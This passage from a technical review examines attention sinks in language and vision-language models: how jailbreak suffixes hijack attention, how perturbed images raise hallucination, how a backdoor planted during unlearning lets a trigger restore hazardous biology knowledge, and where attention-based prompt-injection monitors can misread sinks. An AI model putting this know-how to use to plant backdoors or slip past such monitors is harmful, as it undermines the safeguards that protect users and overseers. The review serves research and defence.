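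Experiments in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 show that the path from the suffix to the template tokens helps cause the jailbreak. Researchers tested this path by blocking attention between parts of the prompt and by copying hidden states from one run to another. Suppressing the suffix's hijacking of the template tokens at least halved attack success and did little harm to the models' ordinary usefulness.

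When the suffix ends the user's message, the template tokens are the only later tokens in the prompt that can attend to a suffix sink, so the two studies examine largely the same connections.

Sinks and hijacking can each occur without the other. A suffix could hijack the template tokens without a sink if sixty tokens each took a little attention and all pushed the same way. It could also contain a sink that gets a lot of attention but adds almost nothing because its value vector is tiny. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open how hijacking relates to directions such as the refusal direction. A reasonable guess is that suffix sinks are one common way to hijack the template tokens, and that one result is a change in the refusal direction. Measuring both effects with the same suffixes and models would show how strongly they correlate.

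Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention the harmful request loses when the attack text is added. They divided the request's share of attention with the attack text present by its share without it. In Gemma 2 9B, the median of this ratio across heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of a GCG search to 0.3 at the end. The suffix stayed 60 tokens long, so this drop came from changes in its content, not its length.

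The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and with two other kinds of jailbreak, one that wraps the request in a written scenario and one that puts many example conversations before it. When Hu and colleagues replaced more and more of the attack text with placeholders, attention returned to the request and the attacks failed more often.

Most of this evidence is correlational. Replacing the attack text also removes whatever else it was doing, and attention that leaves the request could go to BOS instead of a sink in the suffix. Hu and colleagues intervened directly by making the softmax sharper, so that each head concentrates on fewer tokens. This made jailbreaks less successful, but they say the model might either attend more to the harmful request and refuse it, or attend more to the attack text and miss the request altogether. The result therefore doesn't show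 that restoring attention to the request stopped the attacks.

### Jailbreaks that don't fit the sink account

Some evidence suggests that a jailbreak doesn't need a sink. *Mind the Inconspicuous* (2024) reports that certain special tokens with no meaning of their own help jailbreaks even though they draw little attention. In the head examined in Llama 2 7B Chat, these tokens' attention outputs were much smaller than those of a GCG suffix. The paper presents this as an advantage for the attacker because the tokens don't draw attention away from the request, which is nearly the opposite of what a suffix sink does.

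An attack can succeed without removing every sign of harm. Yin (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that the tokens in attack templates suppress particular attention heads while other heads still carry a signal that the request is harmful. Losing a few important heads may be enough to prevent a refusal, so a model's average attention to the request could be misleading.

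Attention may also be a late step in an attack. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* examines GCG attacks on four BERT-related classifiers that can screen text for harmful content. The attack's signal first forms in a small set of feed-forward neurons at the suffix. The suffix's keys then cause other positions to attend to it, which spreads the signal. Suffixes found in separate searches used many of the same neurons.

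Ordinary sinks form in a similar order, with a feed-forward block creating a massive activation that later becomes a key. If jailbreak suffixes work the same way in chat models, the signal would come from the neurons and spread through high attention. But the result may not carry over to chat models, because BERT-type classifiers have no causal mask and don't generate answers.

With closed models, outside researchers can only find suffixes on an open model and see whether they transfer. *AttnGCG* (2024) describes an attack that manipulates attention as part of its search for a suffix. The attack worked better than plain GCG on the older models tested, but transferred poorly to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which were then among the newest. We can't tell from those failures whether suffixes can create sinks in the two models, because a suffix fitted to one model's keys may not match another's.

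### Images that make models hallucinate

Su and colleagues' survey also lists an image attack among those that exploit sinks. In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made small changes to images so that vision-language models would describe objects, properties and relationships that weren't there. The answers had to remain fluent because users would notice gibberish.

The sinks in this case are tokens in the model's answer. In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of pictures, up to 73.5% of the sinks are punctuation, articles and other tokens with little meaning. Wang and colleagues found that the text after a sink matches the picture less closely than the text before it.

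Wang and colleagues trace this to the models' training data. Many of the example descriptions, which GPT-4 wrote, begin with what is visible and end with general remarks or guesses. Models trained on them learn to do the same, and sinks tend to appear where the answer moves from describing the image to these remarks or guesses. They also found that the hidden states of sinks are closer to the average of the image and text inputs than those of other tokens. They propose that the sinks collect a partial and misleading summary, which the model then relies on instead of the picture.

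Alternatively, the sink may mark the change without causing it. A model that has learned to finish with guesses will hallucinate more towards the end of an answer whether or not there is a sink. Similarity to the average input is also weak evidence of a summary, because two hidden states can be similar without sharing information about the particular picture.

The attack is designed to create more sinks in the answer and change what they contain. The attacker needs full access to a vision-language model to alter the picture, but can then use the picture against other models without such access. Wang and colleagues tested three strengths, changing each colour value by at most 2, 5 or 8 out of 255, and compared them with random noise of the same strengths. GPT-4 judged which sentences were hallucinated. The table shows the highest percentage of hallucinated sentences across the three strengths.

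| Model | Original picture | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9% | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | 59.1% | 65.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| Shikra | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.9% |

These models hallucinated in more than half of their sentences even without an attack, and the attack raised that share by about 5 or 6 percentage points. Random noise had almost no effect on the share in InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, so noise alone doesn't explain the attack's effect on those two models. In MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, noise alone produced more than half of the increase. The comparison also depends on the measure. When hallucinated words are counted instead of sentences, noise raised InstructBLIP's rate to 70.2%, almost as high as the 70.8% under attack.

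The attack sometimes worked better on a model it wasn't built for. Pictures made with LLaVA-1.5 raised Shikra's rate of hallucinated sentences by 10.9 points, twice as much as pictures made with Shikra itself. These two models have the same type of image encoder, and Wang and colleagues found that the attack transfers best between such models. On OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures, the attack lowered accuracy by up to 9 points, but accuracy rose slightly in 8 of the 48 combinations of models and attack strengths.

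Wang and colleagues report that the attack also increased hallucinated words by 3.4% in GPT-4o mini and 5.3% in Gemini 1.5 Flash, two closed models from 2024. Random noise caused changes about as large in some of the open models, so these increases are weak evidence that the attack reached the closed models' attention sinks.

If the attack works mainly through sinks, suppressing sinks should block it. OPERA, a method of generating text that penalises the attention pattern typical of sinks, reduced hallucination in general but did not block the attack. In MiniGPT-4, OPERA lowered the hallucination rate on unaltered pictures from 58.1% to 43.7%, but the attack then raised it to as much as 60.8%, a larger increase than without OPERA. In LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA, the attack raised the rate from 50.3% to 55.9%.

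Wang and colleagues suggest that OPERA handles only naturally occurring sinks and misses those the attack creates. Alternatively, the altered pixels may mislead the image encoder, so that the language model describes a distorted picture. To separate these explanations, researchers could make the image encoder's output for the altered picture match its output for the original, or leave the encoder alone and remove only the new sinks. Sinks plausibly contribute to the hallucinations, but their role is less certain than in the repeated-word failure.

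### A backdoor in unlearning

Developers use unlearning to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as copyrighted text or information that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that whoever carries out the unlearning can secretly plant a backdoor. The model passes the usual tests, but a trigger phrase in the prompt restores the knowledge it was supposed to have lost.

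Planting this backdoor requires much more access than writing a jailbreak. The attacker must control the unlearning process, including the data and the model's weights, so being able to send prompts to a closed model isn't enough. They must then persuade others to use the resulting model. A company that downloads an "unlearned" open model could be a victim.

Shang and colleagues tested two unlearning methods on three 7-billion-parameter models. The table shows one method for each model. For books and news articles, the scores measure how well the model reproduces the text word for word and answers questions about it. For biology, the score is accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge.

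| Test | Original model | Normal unlearning | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, word for word (ICLM-7B) | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.7 |
| Books, questions (ICLM-7B) | 45.8 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| News, word for word (Llama 2 7B) | 56.3 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 40.7 |
| News, questions (Llama 2 7B) | 63.7 | 56.6 | 51.8 | 58.9 |
| Hazardous biology (Zephyr-7B) | 67.1 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 58.1 |

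Without the trigger, the backdoored models seemed to have forgotten about as much as the normally unlearned ones, or more, but the trigger brought back most of the lost knowledge. It worked less well when Shang and colleagues used the other unlearning method on biology, raising accuracy only from 29.1% to 38.7%. The backdoor in the table also lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU from 57.5% to 54.0%, a small loss that a careful auditor might notice.

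Shang and colleagues argue that attention sinks make the backdoor possible. A trigger near the beginning of the prompt worked much better than one in the middle or at the end. After training, the model attended far more to an early trigger than the original model did. When the trigger was present, the trained model also had longer value vectors than the original in the first eight positions, which they call the sink region, so these tokens were apparently passing on more information.

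But being close to a sink doesn't make a token a sink, and the tokens just after BOS may have normal keys and values. The extra attention to the trigger could also result from the backdoor training, because the model has to attend to the trigger to respond to it.

The causal mask is a simpler reason why an early trigger might work best. Every token of the question can attend to a trigger that comes before it, so the trigger can change how the model processes the whole question. A trigger at the end can affect only the tokens that follow it, not the hidden states of the question. This would give early triggers an advantage even in a model with no attention sinks.

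Shang and colleagues also report that a trigger's position has much less effect on the success rate of ordinary backdoors, where the trigger makes a model produce some chosen output. This suggests that backdoors don't generally depend on sinks, because if they did, early triggers should have an advantage here too.

In their most direct test, Shang and colleagues set all attention to the first eight positions to zero in the model trained on books. Its word-for-word score with the trigger fell from 90.7 to 0.1, while its scores on unrelated tasks fell by only one to three points. They conclude that sinks are a key mechanism behind the backdoor.

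However, the trigger comes right after BOS, inside the blocked region. Hiding a trigger from the rest of the model would disable almost any backdoor, whether or not it used a sink. With the region blocked, the word-for-word score was 0.1 with or without the trigger, as one would expect if the model could no longer detect it. But the trigger still raised the score on questions from 32.9 to 40.8, so the block can't have removed all of its effect.

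A more informative test would block attention to BOS alone and leave the trigger visible. If the trigger still restored the knowledge, the backdoor would depend on the trigger but not on the model's main sink. Researchers would also need to check that blocking BOS hadn't damaged the model in other ways, since many heads depend on it. Shang and colleagues tested only open models and list larger, closed ones as future work.

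## Do sinks undercut attention-based explanations?

Sinks undercut any explanation that treats a token's attention weight as a measure of its importance, because the token with the highest weight may contribute almost nothing to the answer. Correcting for sinks can make attention maps much more accurate, but the common method of deleting the tokens with the highest weights sometimes removes the part of the input that the user asked about. Security tools that use attention weights to detect attacks face the same problem, and only some of them correct for it.

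### Weight and contribution

What a token adds to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose a head gives a full stop a weight of 0.9 and the word "not" a weight of 0.1. If the full stop's value vector has length 0.1, it adds a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the value vector of "not" has length 2, it adds a vector of length 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. An attention map would make the full stop look nine times as important as "not", although the vector it adds is less than half as long.

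Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the whole product. Token $j$ contributes to token $i$ a vector of size

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert v_j W_O \rVert,$$

where $W_O$ is the learned matrix that maps the head's output to the residual stream. They applied this measure to BERT, using the same Wikipedia text as Clark and colleagues. Judged by weight alone, [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation dominated, as Clark and colleagues had found. Judged by contribution, these tokens generally added little.

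The two factors tend to cancel out at these tokens. For [SEP], the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of the transformed value vector was −0.69, so [SEP] tended to get the most attention where its vector was shortest. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for all other tokens.

This contradicts the natural reading of BERT's attention maps, that the model relies heavily on its special tokens. It also supports Clark and colleagues' proposal that attention to [SEP] is a no-op.

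Weights can also mislead about ordinary words. BERT gives common words much shorter vectors than rare ones (the rank correlation between rarity and length was 0.75), but a word's rarity was almost unrelated to its attention weight. In a German-to-English translation model, contributions matched words with their translations more accurately than weights did.

### The argument over attention as explanation

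Researchers were arguing about attention maps before the term "attention sink" existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested an older type of model, which reads a text word by word in both directions and then applies a single attention layer. They reasoned that if attention explains an answer, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should produce a different answer.

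Attention weights agreed only weakly with how strongly a small change to each word would affect the prediction. The average rank correlation was 0.37 on movie reviews and only about 0.1 on posts about baseball and hockey. Comparing attention with the effect of deleting each word gave similar results. In simpler models that processed each word separately, the correlation was much higher, at about 0.65 on both sets of texts.

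Jain and Wallace then searched for different attention weights that gave the same answer. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste", but a very different set of weights, centred on "was", left the prediction practically unchanged. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had found those weights separately for each text, after detaching attention from the rest of the model, so no trained model had produced them. An average movie review has 179 tokens, which the model reduces to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation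 among several, so finding another doesn't make the original false.

Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced a model to weight every word equally, its score on classifying news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They left out tasks like this and, for the rest, trained new models to give the same answers as the originals with attention weights as different as possible. The training worked, although the weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found.

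They also tested whether the weights contain useful information about the words by imposing weights from different sources on a simple model that sees each word without its context. For predicting diabetes from hospital records, this model scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to produce different ones. The original weights therefore contained some information about which words matter, even though other weights could lead to the same answers.

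Much of the disagreement is about whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes what produced the answer. Someone auditing a model for safety needs a faithful explanation, and one that is only plausible can be harmful. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found that people who saw a biased model's attention judged the model to be unbiased.

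Sinks provide a simple reason why different weights can produce the same output. If a head moves an amount $\delta$ of its attention from token $a$ to token $b$, its output changes by

$$\Delta o_i = \delta\,(v_b - v_a).$$

When both tokens are sinks with very short value vectors, this is close to zero however large $\delta$ is. The attention map can then change completely while the model's behavior barely changes.

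### Sinks in maps of images

This happens in several current vision-language models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (October 2026) covers ten models, seven of which have strong sinks among their image tokens. The researchers used photographs in which a box marks the object each question asks about, so they could check whether a model's attention peaked on that object. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if the model attended evenly to the whole image.

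The sinks depended little on the question, since replacing it with a generic prompt hardly changed the set of sinks in the later layers. But they did depend on the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models, and sinks receive 2% of the in-image attention in one and 24% in the other.

In the seven models with sinks, an image sink's key points in roughly the same direction as the key of the model's main text sink, which is usually the first token. This fits the key-bias theory. In four of these models, copying the text sink's key to eight random image tokens made those tokens receive 91% to 97% of the in-image attention.

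They then removed the sinks by setting the component of each sink's key along this direction to the image's median, without changing its value vector. The table shows the results for the same four models, in which every layer can attend to the whole prompt. The second and third columns describe the layer where sinks were strongest.

| Model | Sinks' share of in-image attention | Size of sinks' contribution relative to head output | Peak on the object, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
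|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 11% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 13% | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 3% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 16% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% |

The models gave the same answer to between 94% and 99% of the questions. Almost all the attention that the sinks lost went back to the text sink. The object got no more than before and became the peak only because the sinks no longer outranked it. Moving so much attention to the text sink changed so little because the other sinks' value vectors are less than a tenth as long as those of a typical image token and point in roughly the same direction as the text sink's.

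For these four models, the original map clearly misrepresented what the model used. The corrected map is better but still unreliable, since its peak missed the object more than half the time in three of the four models.

Choosing a different layer can help as much as removing the sinks. In one middle layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, before the sinks dominate the map, the peak of the unedited map was on the object in 80% of the pictures. The researchers needed the boxes to identify that layer, but someone could choose it using labelled pictures and then use it for others. This wouldn't work for Pixtral-12B, where the peak was on the same sink in every layer.

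Mistakes in the map matter when another program relies on it. The researchers built a method that, when a model becomes uncertain, crops the most-attended region of the image, enlarges it and gives it back to the model. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the object 78% of the time when based on the raw map and 10% when based on the corrected map. Across seven models and four benchmarks, the method raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 with the corrected one.

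### Why Gemma-4 is different

The other three models with sinks are versions of Google's Gemma-4. Most of their layers can attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. When a large image separates the question from the text sink at the start of the prompt, the question's tokens can't attend to that sink in those layers. A few image tokens then receive 63% to 81% of the attention to the image.

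These image tokens appear to replace the text sink. When the researchers shrank the image so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window, the image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%. Most of the difference went to the text before the image. The smaller image also had less detail, which may have contributed to the change.

Gemma-4's sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, unlike the sinks in the other four models. The sinks' combined contribution was 1.0 to 1.2 times as long as the head's whole output, which is possible because other contributions partly cancel it. Removing it left an output that pointed in a very different direction. Editing the keys also changed the 12-billion-parameter version's answers in 15% of cases, and it hardly cleared the attention map.

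The high weights on these tokens therefore reflect what the model uses, and deleting them as meaningless would remove the main input to those layers. What the tokens contain is less certain. They could hold information about the picture, or they could add much the same vector whatever the picture shows, like the broadcasting sinks in vision transformers. Replacing their value vectors with those from another picture would help show which is true.

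### Deleting sinks from the map

The easiest way to correct an attention map is to delete the tokens with the highest attention from it, without changing the model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* compares this with editing the keys. The table shows how often the map's peak was on the object, averaged over the upper half of each model's layers. The thresholds are multiples of the attention each image token would get if the model spread its attention evenly.

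| Model | Raw map | Tokens above 100× deleted | Tokens above 10× deleted | Keys edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 17% | 10% | 39% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 18% | 28% | 66% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% | 9% | 3% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22% | 18% | 5% | 17% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 57% | 47% | 5% | 56% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62% | 50% | 5% | 61% |

In the first four models, deletion helped but usually recovered less than half as much as editing the keys. No single threshold works well, because some sinks and many tokens on the object get 10 to 100 times the attention they would under an even split. A high threshold leaves those sinks in the map, while a low one deletes the object.

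In the last three models, which have only weak sinks or none, deletion made the map worse. In InternVL3-8B, 85% of the tokens above the higher threshold were on the object. A program that treats the most-attended tokens as sinks would therefore mostly delete tokens on the object the user had asked about.

A drawback of editing keys is that the corrected map comes from a slightly different model than the one that answered. This hardly matters when the edited and unedited models give the same answers. In Qwen3-VL-2B, however, they disagreed on 19% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 68% to 61% with the edit. In one early layer, the edit had created a new sink. Limiting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers raised accuracy to 65%, about the same as a repeat run of the unedited model.

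For text, people often delete BOS and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. This hides whether a head was idle. In the earlier example of an idle head, each of the three content tokens would go from 1.7% of the attention to a third, as if the head were attending strongly to all three. Averaging many such heads would make the map noisy. Removing the sink without rescaling would avoid this, because idle heads would then add very little to the average.

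Deleting a sink also leaves the other tokens' relative weights as they were. For two content tokens $j$ and $m$, the ratio is

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{im}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j - q_i \cdot k_m}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

which doesn't involve the sink at all. But the direction of the sink's key can still affect this ratio. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, changed the part of an ordinary token's key that lies along that direction in four vision-language models. Strengthening it raised the token's attention on average if it pointed the same way as the sink's key, and lowered it if it pointed the opposite way. Random changes of the same size had much less effect. One word may therefore outrank another partly because its key resembles the sink's, and this remains true after someone deletes the sink from the map.

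### Better ways to measure importance

Weighting attention by the length of each token's value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, avoids having to decide which tokens are sinks. A token with a short value vector gets a low score, while Gemma-4's image sinks keep a high one. The method also adds little computation, because the model has already computed the attention weights and value vectors.

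But a constant vector can still get a high score. In the four models whose sinks the key edit removed, the text sink's contribution was between 38% and 66% as long as the head's output at the layer tested. The text sink is the first token in all four, so it contains nothing about the picture or the question. One likely reason is that an idle head's whole output is short, so even a tiny vector can make up most of it. Comparing contributions with the residual stream, which is usually much longer, would better show how little such a head adds.

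A vector's length also doesn't reflect its direction, so two large contributions that cancel each other out both look important. A single layer's map refers to hidden states, which by the middle of the network contain information from many other tokens. A large contribution from one word's position may therefore consist of information gathered from another word.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from a causal definition of importance, in which a piece of text matters if removing it makes the model's answer less likely. Testing this directly is expensive, because each removal requires another run of the model. Their method, AT2, learns to predict the results from attention weights. It gives each piece of text $s$ the score

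$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{h} \theta_h\, A_h(s),$$

where $A_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to $s$ while the model writes the answer, and $\theta_h$ is a learned number for how far to trust that head. To learn these numbers, they removed random parts of 2,000 prompts, 32 times each, and measured how the probability of the original answer changed. After this training, AT2 can score new prompts without removing anything.

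In one example, Phi-3.5-mini is given a report of an American football game and writes that a kicker made three field goals, from 27, 21 and 25 yards. AT2 gave high scores to words related to those field goals, while attention averaged over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary word. Across several tasks and three models, AT2 predicted the effects of removing text better than averaged attention or gradients did. It was about as accurate as methods that need at least 32 extra runs for every answer.

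AT2 shows that attention weights contain evidence about what influenced an answer, provided that the reliable heads are identified first. Sinks affect it less because it scores only parts of the supplied text or of the model's reasoning, which excludes BOS, and because it can give a low weight to heads that mostly attend to sinks. But it assigns only one weight to each head, so if a useful head also attends to a full stop when its function isn't needed, AT2 can't discount the full stop without also discounting the head's useful attention.

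Causal tests are the most reliable of these methods, but sinks can distort their results too. Some models produce gibberish without their first few tokens, so a test that removes tokens would rank BOS as one of the most important in a prompt. Replacing a token's contents with those from another prompt is a better way to find out what information a model used, and doing this to BOS changes nothing.

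Removal can also miss information that appears twice. If two sentences in a document give the same date, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged, so both will seem unimportant. Deleting both together avoids this problem, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the length of the document.

### Monitors that read attention

Several tools use attention to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model has to process, such as a web page or an email. The best known is Attention Tracker, which Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, based on the observation that a successful injection draws attention away from the developer's instruction. It adds up the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to that instruction and averages the total over a chosen set of heads $H$:

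$$\text{focus} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\;\sum_{j \in \text{instruction}} \alpha^{(h)}_{j}$$

If the score falls below a threshold, the tool rejects the prompt. To choose the heads, Hung and colleagues compared each head's attention on 30 generated sentences, with and without a simple injection. They kept only the heads where the two sets of results were far apart.

Selecting heads made Attention Tracker much better at detecting one set of attacks against Llama 3 8B. Its AUROC rose from 0.821 with every head to 0.986 with the best 0.3% of heads, or about three of them. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt.

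The formula ignores value vectors and makes no explicit correction for sinks. Choosing heads probably corrects for them partly, since a head that attends to BOS whatever the prompt contains can't separate attacks from harmless prompts. But the chosen heads can still have sinks. For example, one might give 30% of its attention to the instruction, 10% to the data and 60% to BOS. On another prompt, where the head is less active, the figures might be 6%, 2% and 92%. Its focus score would fall from 0.30 to 0.06, as it might during an attack, even though it still attends to the instruction three times as much as to the data.

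Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, correct for this by leaving out BOS and the markers that separate messages in a chat. For each head, they calculate

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{instruction}}}{S_{\text{instruction}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon},$$

where each $S$ is a total attention weight and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.75 for both prompts. The correction doesn't cover punctuation inside the instruction or the data, and like any rescaling it can make a nearly idle head look active.

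BASIS and Attention Tracker detected injections equally well, both with an average AUROC of 1.000 on all six models that Qin and colleagues tested. Sinks evidently don't prevent attention from revealing these injections. A detector can work even if attention weights don't explain the model's answer, as long as attacks change the weights in a consistent way.

The difference matters when predicting whether the model will follow the injected instruction. With one weakly worded instruction, 322 of 500 injections failed to change what Qwen3-8B did, yet Attention Tracker rejected all 322. Qin and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same ratios to predict which injections would succeed. With both classifiers, BASIS rejected only about 40 of the 322 and let through 8 of the 178 that worked. The first classifier used about 10 heads, while the second typically needed 100 to 300, so attention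 to an injected instruction in a few heads is a poor guide to whether the model will follow it.

Other detectors use a classifier that learns which attention weights to rely on. *AlignSentinel* (2026) criticises Attention Tracker for discarding most of the attention map and relying on a threshold that generalises poorly, and instead trains a classifier on the weights from every layer and head. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a detector that learns how much importance to give each head and each token of the response. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) keeps Attention Tracker's approach but replaces the threshold with a trained classifier, and tests it on a model working as an agent. These classifiers can learn to ignore sinks that appear in their training data, but may not recognise unfamiliar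 ones.

Two tools treat very high attention as a clue. *PISanitizer* (2025) looks for peaks in the attention that a long text receives, merges nearby peaks into groups, and removes the strongest group if it exceeds a threshold. A full stop that acts as a sink could also produce a peak in harmless text, so a method like this needs a way to distinguish such peaks from the ones it is meant to remove.

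*AgentWatcher* (2026) deliberately uses sinks to find the text that led an agent to take an action. It looks for tokens that attract a lot of attention, such as full stops, and keeps the text around them. This relies on the idea that punctuation collects information about the passage before it, but the evidence for that, discussed earlier, is mixed and varies between models. If a full stop attracts attention only because idle heads must attend to something, the text around it may have had nothing to do with the action.

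Attention-based monitors are also becoming harder to run. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), which compares several internal signals for detecting injections, applies Attention Tracker to recent Qwen and Gemma models. The Qwen model has full attention in only every fourth layer, so the tool can use fewer heads. The fastest attention software doesn't return attention weights, so the researchers had to use a slower version. Companies that offer closed models could run the monitor themselves, but as Hung and colleagues point out, outsiders usually can't access the attention weights it needs.

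## Would removing or regulating sinks make models safer?

Removing attention sinks would probably make a model easier to inspect, and it might prevent the false sinks that cause the repeated-word failure. However, the main experiments on sink-free models didn't test whether these models are harder to jailbreak. Developers have adopted sink-free designs for other reasons, such as accuracy, stable training and handling long texts. One defence, Surgery, keeps the sinks and uses them during fine-tuning to make a model less likely to learn harmful behaviour. None of these methods stops a model from computing at filler tokens.

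### Letting a head attend to nothing

The simplest change is to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax function. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, call the result softmax-1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_{m \le i}\exp(s_{im})}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is token $i$'s score for token $j$. Since $e^0 = 1$, the extra term acts like a token that always scores 0 and has a value vector of zero. A head can therefore keep its output close to zero by giving every real token a strongly negative score. For example, three tokens that each score −4 would get a third of the attention each under ordinary softmax, but only 1.7% each under softmax-1, where the other 95% goes to the extra term and adds nothing to the output.

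Kaul and colleagues trained two small GPT-2 models that differed only in this respect. The first token's share of all attention fell from 46% to 4%, with no effect on the model's performance or the stability of training. But very large activations remained. They traced these to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the updates to each parameter separately. Plain gradient descent didn't produce these activations but trained more slowly, so the researchers designed a version of Adam that avoids them.

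The practical benefit is that models are easier to compress. Developers save memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, but this works badly when a few activations are enormous. A basic 4-bit method raises Llama 2 7B's perplexity from 7.7 to over 190,000. The perplexity of a 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 trained with both changes rose only from 13.3 to 13.6.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the 1 with a number that each head $h$ learns:

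$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b_h) + \sum_{m \le i}\exp(s_{im})}$$

If $b_h$ is 0, this is softmax-1, and a higher $b_h$ makes it easier for the head to stay idle. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so the change adds only 2,304 numbers to a model with 117 billion parameters. Half of the layers can attend only to a window of 128 tokens. In a longer text, heads in those layers can't reach the first token, so without a built-in sink they would need some other one.

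*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) found that gpt-oss has no attention sinks on real tokens and no massive activations, but does have "residual sinks", entries of the hidden state that are large at every token, not just the first. Like massive activations, they shrink the other entries during rescaling. Kaul and colleagues' leftover activations also appeared at every position, so they may be residual sinks too.

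Built-in sinks were less effective in MiniMax's tests and in DeepSeek-V4, where the first token still drew substantial attention.

### A gate on the head's output

A gate leaves softmax alone and reduces what the head writes. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output $o_i$ by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's rescaled hidden state $\tilde{h}_i$:

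$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(\tilde{h}_i W_g)$$

The matrix $W_g$ is learned, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. When the gate is near zero, the head outputs almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 designs, mostly in a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens. In the table, the largest activation is an average over layers.

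| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 | 58.8% |
| Separate for every entry of every head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 | 60.8% |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 | 60.1% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 | 60.1% |
| On the value vectors instead of the output | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 | 59.2% |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 | 59.0% |
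| Never less than half open | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 | 60.1% |

Only gates that could close separately for each head, depending on the current token, came close to removing the sink. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their own models. A single gate shared by all heads at a token left more sinks and slightly higher perplexity, and gates that depended only on the token's position or identity didn't remove sinks either.

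Gating the value vectors cut the largest activation by almost 90% but left much of the sink in place, so reducing large activations does not necessarily remove the sink. Peng and colleagues changed the attention mask in a way that strengthened the sink while making the norms of hidden states much smaller.

Removing the sink accounts for only part of the gain in accuracy. The gate in the last row hardly changed the sink but still achieved about half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. The shared gate achieved 85% of that improvement with 30% of attention still on the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra non-linear step that a gate adds between two matrices, which lets the head compute a wider range of functions. A developer could therefore get much of the gain and still have a model with strong sinks.

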